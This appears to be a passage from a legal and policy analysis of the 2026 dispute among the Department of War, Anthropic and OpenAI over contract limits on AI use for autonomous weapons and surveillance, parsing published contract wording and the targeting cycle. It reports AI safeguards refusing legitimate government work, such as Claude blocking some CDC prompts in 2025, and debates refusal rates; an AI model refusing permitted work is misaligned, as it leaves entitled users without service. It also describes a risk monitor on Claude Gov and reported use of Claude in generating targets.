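The Department's main argument is about democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the law, and military officers answer to both, while a technology company answers to its owners. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Some critics of the Department share part of this view. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026) that companies were gaining power over decisions in war that are a state's obligation.

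Michael also had a practical objection. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he said, "nor can I predict the future." A list written in 2026 would bind units in situations that nobody had considered, where people might have 90 seconds to act.

Michael's most serious charge was that a supplier could fail troops during an operation. After the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, someone at Anthropic asked Palantir, which had provided Claude through its software, how the military had used the model in the raid. Michael said Anthropic had implied it might withdraw the software or add a guardrail if it disapproved. Anthropic denied this and said it had discussed only routine technical matters.

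A supplier's "veto" could mean refusing a use before signing or interfering while an operation is under way. If the supplier refuses before signing, commanders know the limit and can buy something else for that task. Interfering during an operation would be far more dangerous, but the evidence that Anthropic had or wanted that power is weak. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it, and cannot see the Department's prompts. Amodei had also confirmed to the Department that Anthropic had no objection to the use its executive had asked about. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage restrictions.

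Some of the Department's concerns remain valid despite these findings. A supplier can end a contract or refuse to provide the next model, and a commander may hesitate if lawyers cannot agree whether a use is forbidden. The contract can reduce both problems by requiring the supplier to continue service during a dispute and by defining the forbidden use precisely.

### Anthropic's case for two exceptions

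Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons, which take people "out of the loop entirely", might prove critical to national defence, but he objected that today's most capable models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. In *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* (Shah, 2026), a source close to the company called this a product safety judgment and did not accuse the Department of planning such a use. The source said models behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, which in a weapon could mean "friendly fire, mission failure or unintended escalation".

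Amodei also argued that the oversight needed to replace a soldier's judgment does not exist yet. He offered to work with the Department to make the models more reliable, but said it had not accepted.

In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) answered the charge of meddling by distinguishing operational decisions, which he left to the military, from "high-level usage areas". A supplier can rule out a category of use in advance without having to approve individual strikes. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

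The Department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and Anthropic does not supervise those tests. If officials tested a model for use in a weapon and were satisfied, it is not obvious why the supplier's doubts about its reliability should prevail. Anthropic can reply that it trained the model and has seen more of its failures. But it does not need to know better than the Department to refuse a sale. A supplier's freedom to decline a use is the counterpart of the Department's freedom to choose another supplier, which the district court noted nobody disputes.

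That bargain is less equal when there are few suppliers. In February, Claude was one of the few models available for classified work, so Anthropic's refusal carried more weight than an ordinary vendor's would have. The Department's later agreements with seven companies weaken this objection.

If Anthropic's objections are about reliability and oversight, the exception should be drafted to lapse once a model passes agreed tests and the oversight is in place. A permanent ban would need a moral argument, which Anthropic did not make about weapons.

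### OpenAI's case for safeguards it controls

A usage policy depends on the customer following it, and the supplier may be unable to check. OpenAI argued that other labs had weakened their technical safeguards for national security work and "relied primarily on usage policies". It proposed combining a cloud-only service, classifiers that it runs and updates itself, security-cleared OpenAI staff working with the Department, and contract terms on top of existing law. It asked the Department to offer the same terms to every lab.

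The district court's findings support OpenAI's criticism in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's policy for the Department's work was purely contractual, and the company had no technical way to enforce it. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had a monitor that scored the risk of each prompt, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores.

OpenAI's approach, however, is more exposed to the Department's complaint about vetoes, because a classifier can stop a request in the middle of an operation and Anthropic's policy could not. Safeguards sometimes block legitimate government work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A similar refusal during an air attack could lead to deaths.

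The Department seems to have considered how often a supplier's models refuse requests. The Intercept obtained a contract document through a freedom of information lawsuit that describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the phrase came from a draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the Department had agreed to remove it. A government lawyer confirmed the document as the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The Department later said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. In the version signed on 27 February, the text of the corresponding section is blacked out.

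Khlaaf took "minimal refusal" to mean "little or no safeguards". That may be too strong, since a model could also refuse less because it mistakes fewer harmless requests for harmful ones. But this approach has a weakness, because a supplier that controls its safety stack can still agree, in another part of the contract, to make the stack block very little. The contract should therefore state which requests the supplier may block, who can ask it to lift a block, and how fast it must answer.

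OpenAI's defenders also questioned whether an explicit exclusion would have protected anyone better. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships, argued that critics could not distrust the government's reading of laws and contracts while trusting Anthropic's restrictions to hold. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* answered that an explicit exclusion leaves less room for interpretation. Mulligan's argument holds if the government is willing to break its word, particularly if the supplier cannot see how it uses the model. But contract disputes more often arise because people read the same words differently, and an explicit exclusion helps in those cases.

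### Whether other military suppliers restrict use

Makers of missiles and aircraft set operating limits, such as a maximum speed or temperature, and a commander who exceeds them accepts the risk. They do not normally sell on condition that the Department avoid a certain kind of mission, so by this comparison Anthropic was asking for something unusual.

Software suppliers, by contrast, routinely limit who may copy, change or share their products. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* places the Anthropic dispute among wider tensions between the Department and AI developers over intellectual property and the permitted scope of use. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, written by government contracts lawyers, describes usage policies as common among AI vendors. The procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman notes that other transaction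 agreements can also include such restrictions.

The Department had itself accepted Anthropic's restrictions. While they were in force, it granted the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, then awarded it the July 2025 agreement.

Supplier usage policies were not new, but Anthropic's had a different purpose. An ordinary software licence mostly protects the supplier's revenue and trade secrets, while Anthropic's policy ruled out a kind of warfare. The best reason for treating a general-purpose model differently from a missile is that the Department buys and tests a missile for one job, but can give a language model jobs that neither side has tested.

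Even so, an operating limit warns the user, whereas Anthropic's exception forbids the use. If reliability were the only concern, a written warning and a disclaimer of responsibility might be enough. But Amodei said Anthropic would not "knowingly provide a product" that endangered troops and civilians. This refusal to take part rests more on the supplier's freedom to decline business than on any special technical knowledge.

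### What "lawful" rules out

An any-lawful-use clause excludes some autonomous weapons. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, and attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A weapon too unreliable for anyone to use within those rules would be unlawful whatever the contract said.

An any-lawful-use clause does not exclude autonomous weapons as a class, because no US statute bans them and Directive 3000.09 provides a route to approving them. If three senior officials approve a drone that hunts for tanks on its own, and its use complies with the law of war, the clause permits the Department to put the supplier's model in the drone, which Anthropic's exception would have prohibited.

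According to The Decoder, Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, has argued that Anthropic's demands essentially matched existing US rules, including the directive. This is mistaken on weapons, because the directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

It is also unclear whether "lawful" covers Department policy. The directive binds officials, but the Department wrote it and can amend it, and a use that breaches internal policy does not necessarily break the law. A supplier that wants the directive to apply should name it in the clause. OpenAI's contract names it only in a sentence about testing, and the limit on directing autonomous weapons refers only to "Department policy".

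Under a bare any-lawful-use clause, the Department's own lawyers are the first to assess whether a use is lawful, often in secret. A Pentagon official told Semafor that "The Pentagon has only given out lawful orders," but a supplier that disagrees has to learn of the use before it can object.

The Department can reasonably reply that Congress knows about autonomous weapons and has legislated on them, requiring notices and reports but not imposing a ban. A company that adds its own ban would therefore be filling a gap that elected politicians chose to leave. Amodei partly accepts this point. In an interview published by The Singju Post (2026), he called on Congress to set formal guardrails, but he disagrees with the Department about what a supplier should do until then.

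### What a written exception would cost the Department

On 26 February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, it is fair to ask why the Department would not put that in the contract.

Parnell's statement is narrower than it sounds. The US considers both the commander who orders an attack and the operator who launches the weapon to be involved, even if the weapon then selects its own targets. His statement could therefore be accurate without ruling out weapons that Anthropic's exception would cover. Michael was more direct, telling Pirate Wires that Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, would need automation because people could not identify and shoot down a missile from orbit in 90 seconds.

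The Department was also negotiating with other suppliers. Shoker thought that conceding Anthropic's terms would have set a precedent, and the timing makes this plausible. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found that Google, OpenAI and xAI all signed follow-up agreements for classified networks soon afterwards. If each supplier insisted on different limits, a commander would have to know what each model was allowed to do. The government has since made it riskier for suppliers to insist on their own limits. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, directs agencies to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes.

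These drawbacks are real, but they lie mostly in the future. As of April 2026 there was no public evidence of a frontier model in an autonomous weapon, and Michael's examples do not show why an interceptor would need a general-purpose language model when specialised software already tracks and classifies missiles. An exception limited to such models, with an expiry date, would have restricted the Department little in 2026. The Department's objection makes more sense as a defence of the principle that suppliers do not set such limits, which would count against even a carefully drafted exception.

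### Drafting an exception from the directive's own terms

Where the Department is willing to accept an exception, the contract can borrow categories that its officials already use. This would answer much of Michael's complaint about having to foresee every scenario. A clause might read:

> The Department will not use the Model to select or engage targets in an autonomous weapon system, as defined in Directive 3000.09 of 25 January 2023, except (a) in an operator-supervised system that paragraph 1.2.d exempts from senior review, or (b) to intercept missiles in flight.

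In one of Michael's examples, a laser shoots down hundreds of drones descending on a base at night while everyone is asleep. The clause's first exemption covers this, provided someone is awake to supervise the laser. It also covers missiles aimed at a staffed base or a crewed ship. It probably does not cover Golden Dome, which would defend a whole country rather than one installation or platform, so the clause needs separate wording on intercepting missiles. The clause still forbids a drone that searches a valley for tanks, even if senior officials have approved it.

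The directive already distinguishes between defensive and offensive weapons by exempting certain defensive uses from senior review. The Department has to apply that distinction whatever its contracts say, even though Michael might object that he recognises no such distinction. He has a point about hardware, since troops can use the same drone or laser for either purpose.

Two additions to the contract would address the worst fears on each side. The first would state that nobody needs the supplier's permission during an operation, and that disputes go to named officials afterwards. The second would end the exception once the model has passed tests that both sides agreed in advance.

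A supplier that cannot get any exception to an any-lawful-use clause still has some control over what it delivers. The clause lets the Department use the product it has bought, but does not by itself require the supplier to build a version that runs on a weapon, connect the model to one or write the software that links them. A supplier that wants to stay out of autonomous weapons should therefore read the list of deliverables as closely as the clause on use, and check whether the Department can add to that list without its consent.

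## Reading the published contract language

OpenAI accepted the any-lawful-use clause and, on 28 February 2026, published its red lines alongside some of the contract's wording. It is the only supplier to have released contract text that outsiders can compare with its public promise on autonomous weapons.

OpenAI lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as a red line, without conditions, but the contract bars that use only where another rule already requires human control.

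| Subject | Red line | Contract text of 28 February | Contract text added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No use to direct them | No use to "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Department policy "requires human control" | None |
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities" | The system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance |
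| High-stakes decisions | No automated ones, such as "social credit" systems | No use to take over decisions that need human approval "under the same authorities" | None |

Early news coverage reported that the Pentagon had agreed to OpenAI's red lines. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker asked whether OpenAI had instead agreed to the Pentagon's. The published text on weapons suggests that her question was justified.

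Text that the government releases also needs careful reading. The Intercept's lawsuit obtained more than 400 pages of AI contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. The request excluded drafts and none of the documents was marked as a draft, yet they included the "minimal refusal rates" version that the Department later disowned. The release also helps identify the legal form of the 27 February agreement. The Intercept describes it as an update to OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal, which suggests that it too is an "other transaction".

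### "All lawful purposes"

Under the published paragraph, the Department may use the "AI System" for "all lawful purposes", but the use must respect "applicable law", fit "operational requirements" and follow "well-established safety and oversight protocols".

Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, read the paragraph phrase by phrase and found that these qualifications add almost nothing. "Applicable law" repeats "lawful", and "operational requirements" are whatever the Department's operations need. They considered the reference to protocols the vaguest part, because no such established protocols exist yet and the military could probably write its own.

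They may have dismissed the protocols too quickly. Some version of Directive 3000.09 has been in force since 2012, and its testing rules and senior review are natural candidates for "well-established" protocols. That wording also suggests that a newly written procedure would not count. A supplier could therefore argue that the permission does not cover using its model in a weapon that skipped a required senior review. That argument would be hard to win, since the paragraph does not name any protocol and includes "operational requirements" in the same list.

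### "Independently direct autonomous weapons"

The next sentence contains the limit on weapons. Its first qualification is the word "independently", which is not in the red line. If a model proposes a target and an officer approves it after even a brief look, the Department can say that the model did not act independently. The red line might still cover that use, depending on what "direct" means.

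The Department could go further and argue that a model working under a commander's orders is never independent. That reading of "independent" is too narrow, because every weapon operates under someone's orders and the sentence would then forbid nothing.

The published text does not define "autonomous weapons" either. The contract's next sentence cites the directive, so the directive's definition is the obvious one to use. That definition would cover the Phalanx gun as well as a drone that hunts for tanks. A drafter should adopt it expressly, because otherwise a lawyer for either side could argue for the looser everyday meaning.

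### Where a rule "requires human control"

The condition at the end of the clause has the largest effect. The limit applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so anyone applying it has to find a law, regulation or policy that requires such control.

No US statute bans autonomous weapons as a class, so the directive is the main candidate for a rule requiring human control. However, the directive never uses the phrase "human control". Its standard, as The Decoder pointed out, is appropriate human judgment. US officials have been careful to distinguish control from judgment, most recently at the Geneva talks the month after OpenAI signed its contract.

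The closest wording is in the glossary, where the Department of Defense lets a semi-autonomous weapon automate many tasks provided that "operator control is retained" over the decision to select targets. But this only defines a class of weapon. If the operator gives up that control, the weapon is classed as autonomous, and the Department may still field it after senior review or under an exemption.

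On a broad reading, "human control" loosely means "human judgment". The directive requires every weapon it covers to allow appropriate human judgment, so the condition would always be met, and the contract would bar a model from independently directing any autonomous weapon. That is close to OpenAI's red line. In support of this reading, courts generally prefer an interpretation that gives a clause some effect, and OpenAI said at the time that the contract protected its red lines. But if the condition is always met, the parties had no reason to write it. The Department could also argue that the commander who launched the weapon supplied all the judgment the directive requires.

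At the other extreme, the clause forbids nothing, because no rule requires "human control" of an autonomous weapon in so many words. There is even a logical problem. A weapon whose operator must keep control over target selection is semi-autonomous by definition, so policy could never require that control of an autonomous one. Several critics came close to this view:

- Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer, concluded that the contract permits any autonomous weapon the law permits.
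- Howard and Versweyveld wrote that the sentence adds no "significant constraint" to the permission before it.
- Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, endorsed a remark by Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, who called the published text "all lawful use" followed by material that was mostly "window dressing".

A reading between these two avoids the logical problem by making the clause depend on how the Department has approved the particular weapon. If a drone can choose its own targets but the Department has approved it only for use with an operator choosing them, policy requires human control of that drone, and the clause forbids using a model to take over the choice. The clause would also apply if senior officials had approved an autonomous weapon on condition that a person confirm certain strikes. It would not apply to a weapon they had approved to find and attack targets on its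 own, which is the use most people would expect the red line to prevent.

This middle reading is the most convincing, because under it every part of the sentence has an effect. The sentence then forbids little that the Department's rules do not already forbid. But it lets OpenAI treat a use that breaks only internal policy as a breach of contract, which a bare any-lawful-use clause might not. Howard and Versweyveld quote Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, who identified following Department policy as the only real restriction beyond following the law. He added that the Department can change its policy whenever it wants.

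### The sentence on testing

The paragraph's last sentence begins "Per DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)" and requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment.

Howard and Versweyveld read this sentence as a statement of fact about the directive, which creates no duty under the contract. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less certain. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, he could see a case that the sentence ties the parties to the 2023 version, though he thought the directive would be little barrier in practice. OpenAI can argue that the sentence is binding because it says "must", and because a mere statement of fact would be out of place in a paragraph about permitted uses. But "per" attributes the duty to the directive, whereas "The Department will test" would have made it an obligation under the contract.

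The sentence also paraphrases the directive imprecisely. It leaves out the requirement that systems work against "adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures, which is among the hardest parts of testing a weapon. It also omits the word "weapon", so on its face it covers an autonomous supply truck, which the directive excludes. In a dispute, each side could rely on whichever text suited it. Citing the directive's paragraph numbers would have prevented this.

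The sentence on testing also makes it harder to argue that the contract rules out autonomous weapons. If the parties had agreed that the Department would never use AI in "autonomous" systems, they would not have needed to mention testing it in them.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI did not claim that the sentence on weapons was enough on its own. When asked whether the Department could use its models to power autonomous weapons, the company replied that it was "confident that this cannot happen". It cited its safety stack, the cloud-only deployment, the contract language and existing law, and said its own staff would provide additional assurance.

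OpenAI's main response to Anthropic's concern about fully autonomous weapons was that the contract covers only cloud deployment, and powering such a weapon would require edge deployment. Astral Codex Ten and The Decoder objected that a model in a data centre can send a drone instructions over a radio link, much as a remote pilot can. According to Zvi, Anthropic also saw little value in the restriction because it expected the models to run in the cloud anyway.

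The published contract text does not mention the cloud, the safety stack or OpenAI's staff. OpenAI lists all three as parts of the agreement and says it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack, but these are the company's summaries. Without the contract wording, outsiders cannot tell whether the Department promised to accept them or only knew about them.

This matters because the safety stack may conflict with the permission for all lawful purposes. Tillipman asked which provision would prevail if the stack blocked a lawful use, and called the tension unresolved. Zvi, drawing partly on private sources, says the Department and Anthropic fought so hard over wording because both believed an all-lawful-use clause legally barred suppliers from building safeguards to refuse requests that were lawful and otherwise safe. Zvi does not vouch for that theory. If it is right, a narrow weapons clause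 also weakens the safety stack, because OpenAI could not legally design the stack to block anything the contract allows.

OpenAI's best reply would depend on the contract's definition of "AI System", which OpenAI has not published. If the term means the models together with their safeguards, the Department has permission to use a system that refuses some requests, so a refusal does not breach the contract. If it means only the models, a refusal looks like interference with a right the Department has bought. In *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, Tillipman suggested that OpenAI's control over its infrastructure might restrict the Department more in practice than the express limits Anthropic wanted, but this is plausible only if the contract protects that control.

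Remarks by OpenAI's leaders and staff do not settle the point. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees he hoped that having the best models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests he was counting at least partly on the Department's tolerance. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, wrote that the company was "not looking for loopholes" in its red lines. His statement is good evidence of how OpenAI means to run its safeguards, but not of whether the Department might look for loopholes.

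### The surveillance wording of 2 March

The original text on surveillance had the same weakness as the text on weapons, because it prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" only by reference to existing authorities. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that those authorities allow government agencies to buy personal data from brokers, and that using AI to analyse enough of it may amount to mass surveillance (Fortune, 2026).

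On 2 March OpenAI announced additional language, quoting two provisions from the contract. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the Department "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with commercially acquired data. OpenAI also said the Department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service, but it summarised this affirmation rather than quoting contract language.

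The surveillance provision states its own prohibition rather than relying on another rule to require one, but lawyers still found loopholes. Tillipman reads its opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", as letting the Pentagon decide what the limit means. The word "intentionally" may also mean that the prohibition does not cover information about Americans obtained as a by-product of other work.

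Carson, whose comments Zvi reproduces, imagined how an "evil" Pentagon general counsel would attack the new text. The lawyer would give "surveillance" its narrow meaning in intelligence law, which excludes analysing purchased data. They would also note that "the Department understands" is weaker than plainly stating what the limitation prohibits. But Carson thought that, applied in good faith, the language would restrict something the law currently allows. The Department therefore accepted a limit beyond existing law less than two months after Hegseth called for models free of such constraints.

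OpenAI's update does not discuss the weapons sentence, which most likely stayed the same because people were complaining about something else. Tillipman attributes the amendment to public backlash, not legal review. Users were boycotting the company, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and much of the detailed criticism was about purchased data.

The surveillance change was also easier for the Department to accept. By OpenAI's account, officials already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. They do have plans for automated weapons, such as Golden Dome.

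OpenAI may also have believed that cloud-only deployment had settled the question of weapons. But if its models really cannot power such weapons under the contract, an unconditional ban would have cost the Department nothing. A weapons sentence in the style of the March amendment might have read:

> The AI System shall not be used to direct autonomous weapon systems, as defined in Directive 3000.09 of 25 January 2023, whether or not Department policy permits that use.

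This would put the red line into the contract, without the opening reference to applicable laws or the word "intentionally". It would also prohibit using the model to direct a missile defence system that selects its own targets, so the Department would probably ask for exceptions.

### Terms accepted by other suppliers

Much less is public about the other contracts, and the quality of the evidence varies.

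| Supplier | Limit on autonomous weapons | What the public has |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Only where another rule requires human control | Contract text the company published |
| Google, 2026 | "Should not" be used for them without appropriate human oversight and control | Press reports quoting the contract |
| xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, 2026 | Reportedly similar to Google's | A trade press summary, with no wording |
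| Anthropic, 2025 | Reportedly none without a human in the kill chain | The company's brief summary and a commentator's account |

Google confirmed in late April that it had signed a classified deal, which The Next Web described as allowing "any lawful government purpose". Google did not publish the contract, but eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* repeats wording first reported by the technology news site The Information. Under that wording, the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons, including target selection, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control".

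This language is better than OpenAI's sentence in two ways. It mentions target selection, and it sets its own standard of oversight, so readers don't have to look for one in the Department's policies. But "not intended for" only describes a purpose, and "should not" is usually advice rather than a duty, which "shall not" would create. Like the directive, the language doesn't define "appropriate".

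Other reported terms weaken the limit further. Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. According to Tom's Hardware, it must also help modify its safety settings and filters when the government asks. If so, Google gave up the protection OpenAI relies on most.

Google itself seems to have wanted the qualified wording. The Information reported during the negotiations that the company had proposed language containing the word "appropriate". Its public position is qualified in the same way. In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), a Google spokesperson said that AI should not be used for autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". Axios reported that Google and OpenAI both say they have the same red lines, but OpenAI's position has no such exception. Google's public promise is weaker, though it is closer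 to what its contract reportedly contains.

Anthropic had refused similar language. Zvi quotes a term that Emil Michael said the Department wanted, under which the Department would "ensure appropriate human oversight is in place" and keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers considered "as appropriate" a loophole. Zvi explains that officials might decide an override was inappropriate because an enemy could exploit it, and the promise would then have no effect.

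None of the contract wording for xAI, Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia is public. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* describes their terms, and OpenAI's, as similar to Google's. That description is a rough guide at best, because OpenAI's published sentence differs from Google's in important ways. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Department announced agreements with eight companies on 1 May, one more than early reports had counted. As of September 2026, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the other suppliers' contracts for classified networks.

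Anthropic has stated that its contracts never included the two disputed uses. This could mean that the contracts expressly banned them, or only that neither was on a list of approved uses. Zvi reports that the 2025 contract explicitly prohibited both uses, one of which was autonomous weapons "without a human in the kill chain", and had no all-lawful-use clause. Some of his details are doubtful. For example, he wrote that the monitoring software around Claude Gov could refuse requests, but the district court later found that it could not block anything.

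If Zvi is right about the prohibition, Anthropic's limit was stricter than OpenAI's because it did not depend on what the Department's own policy required. It would still have been open to dispute, since the officer who orders a launch is also a human in the kill chain. OpenAI's claim that its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's would then have to rest on its technical safeguards and staff rather than on its weapons clause.

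## Deciding what counts as directing an autonomous weapon

OpenAI's red line rules out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", and its contract places limits on using its models to "independently direct" them. Neither text explains what a model must do to count as directing a weapon.

The closest thing to a definition of directing in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 is in paragraph 1.2.b, which requires appropriate care from "persons who authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" autonomous weapons. The paragraph lists these as separate activities. Authorising means giving permission and operating means working the weapon itself, so directing its use most naturally means telling the weapon or its crew what to attack, where and when. The Department wrote the paragraph for soldiers and commanders, and it does not settle what the word means for software.

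### The targeting cycle

For targets that turn up during an operation, US forces divide the kill chain into six steps. Strikes planned days ahead go through a longer process but involve much the same decisions. A language model could help with every step:

1. Find: sensors or intelligence reports turn up a possible target. A model can search intercepted messages and field reports for leads.
2. Fix: analysts work out what the object is and exactly where it is. A model can compare reports from different sources and point out contradictions.
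3. Track: sensors follow the object as it moves. Specialised software does most of this, though a model can alert the staff when reports stop agreeing.
4. Target: the staff choose a weapon, check the legal position and the risk to civilians, and obtain approval. A model can rank targets, suggest weapons and draft the order.
5. Engage: the order reaches a crew or a weapon, which attacks. A model can translate the order into instructions for a machine, or change those instructions after launch.
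6. Assess: analysts check what the strike did. A model can summarise the evidence and recommend another strike.

In the Maven Smart System, several of these steps take place on one screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the sequence. Image-recognition software finds possible targets in live drone or satellite video and puts a yellow box around each. A user selects one, and the system proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Department's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

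Most of that sequence does not need a language model, because image recognition draws the yellow boxes and a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft. Language models let users ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the government's mapping and imagery agency, said they also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop possible responses. A limit in a language model supplier's contract therefore covers only part of the kill chain, which excludes the image recognition software.

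### Reported use in targeting

Claude had supplied Maven's language-model functions up to the time CSIS wrote. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, about ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it. Stanley said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to deliver more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration was authentic.

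These figures describe the whole campaign, so they do not measure Claude's contribution. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* repeats reports that Claude helped orchestrate the first day's attacks, but "orchestrate" could mean anything from summarising intelligence to assigning aircraft. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports a more modest description from US Central Command, which ran the campaign, of tools for managing enormous amounts of data quickly. The Washington Post reported more specifically that Claude generated proposed targets. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that several militaries already use AI in targeting, and that the new element in Iran appears to be the scale and pace of the strikes.

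A Defense Department official has also described how generative AI might rank targets, according to *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), the Genetic Literacy Project's excerpt of a longer news report. Staff would give a model a list of possible targets and ask which to strike first, and people would then vet its recommendations. The official did not confirm that this had happened.

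In June the Department announced Agent Network, the battle-management project from Hegseth's January memorandum. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". This denial is fairly broad because "or" makes it cover choosing a target even if a person later orders the strike. But the agents start looking for things to act on without waiting for an officer to ask a question.

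The Department's targeting doctrine seems to be moving the same way. Bloomberg reported in June that the Pentagon had approved a revised version in April without publishing it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), an article in a Beninese newspaper, summarises that report. The existing rules assume that a human operator starts each action, while under the revision AI could start some steps with a person supervising. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. That can be consistent with the revision, because software that detects a convoy and moves a surveillance drone to watch it has started a step in the targeting cycle without choosing anything to attack.

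There is less evidence about language models commanding drone swarms. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, a research testbed where leaders can draw on a shared map to direct AI agents. It is a planning experiment, but a similar interface could pass orders to armed drones. The Army describes the leaders as directing the agents and the software as carrying out their intent, and the Department would probably want to describe a swarm the same way.

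### Three readings of "direct"

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the coalition air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. People who accept this distinction can still disagree about at which step support becomes control.

On the narrowest reading, a model directs a weapon only when it gives the final command to attack. This matches how officials talk. Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens by quoting Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who wrote that people would always make the final decisions on "what to shoot" and when. A final command is also easy to check, because it is a single event that a system can record.

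Once a crew has launched an autonomous weapon, the weapon determines when to strike, without a command for each attack. A model could send such a weapon to search for targets in a particular valley and never give a final command to attack, so a reading that requires one would miss many of the cases the limit is supposed to cover.

A wider reading also counts choosing the target, or deciding which weapon attacks which target. This is closer to ordinary English, in which an ambulance dispatcher directs ambulances by telling the drivers where to go. It also fits the directive's list, where final approval would come under "authorize", and the way the directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, published by the National Defense University, draws a similar line. It proposes more freedom for systems that gather intelligence, but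 immediate human approval for target designation and engagement.

The widest reading of "directing" includes influencing the choice of targets by ranking or recommending them. If a staff has to handle 1,000 targets in a day, the order of the list may determine which ones anyone looks at. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said that planners now ask AI to work out how to attack a set of targets and to build the kill chains for doing it. He said that people with many kinds of expertise check one another on a conventional planning staff, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the host concluded from an interview with Michael Horowitz that generals who trust their dashboards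 too much are a bigger risk than killer drones.

An early mistake can also survive every later step. According to NOTUS, US forces hit an Iranian girls' school that their records labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. The reports do not establish that a language model caused the error, but they show that the approving officer's information can already be wrong when a target reaches the top of the list.

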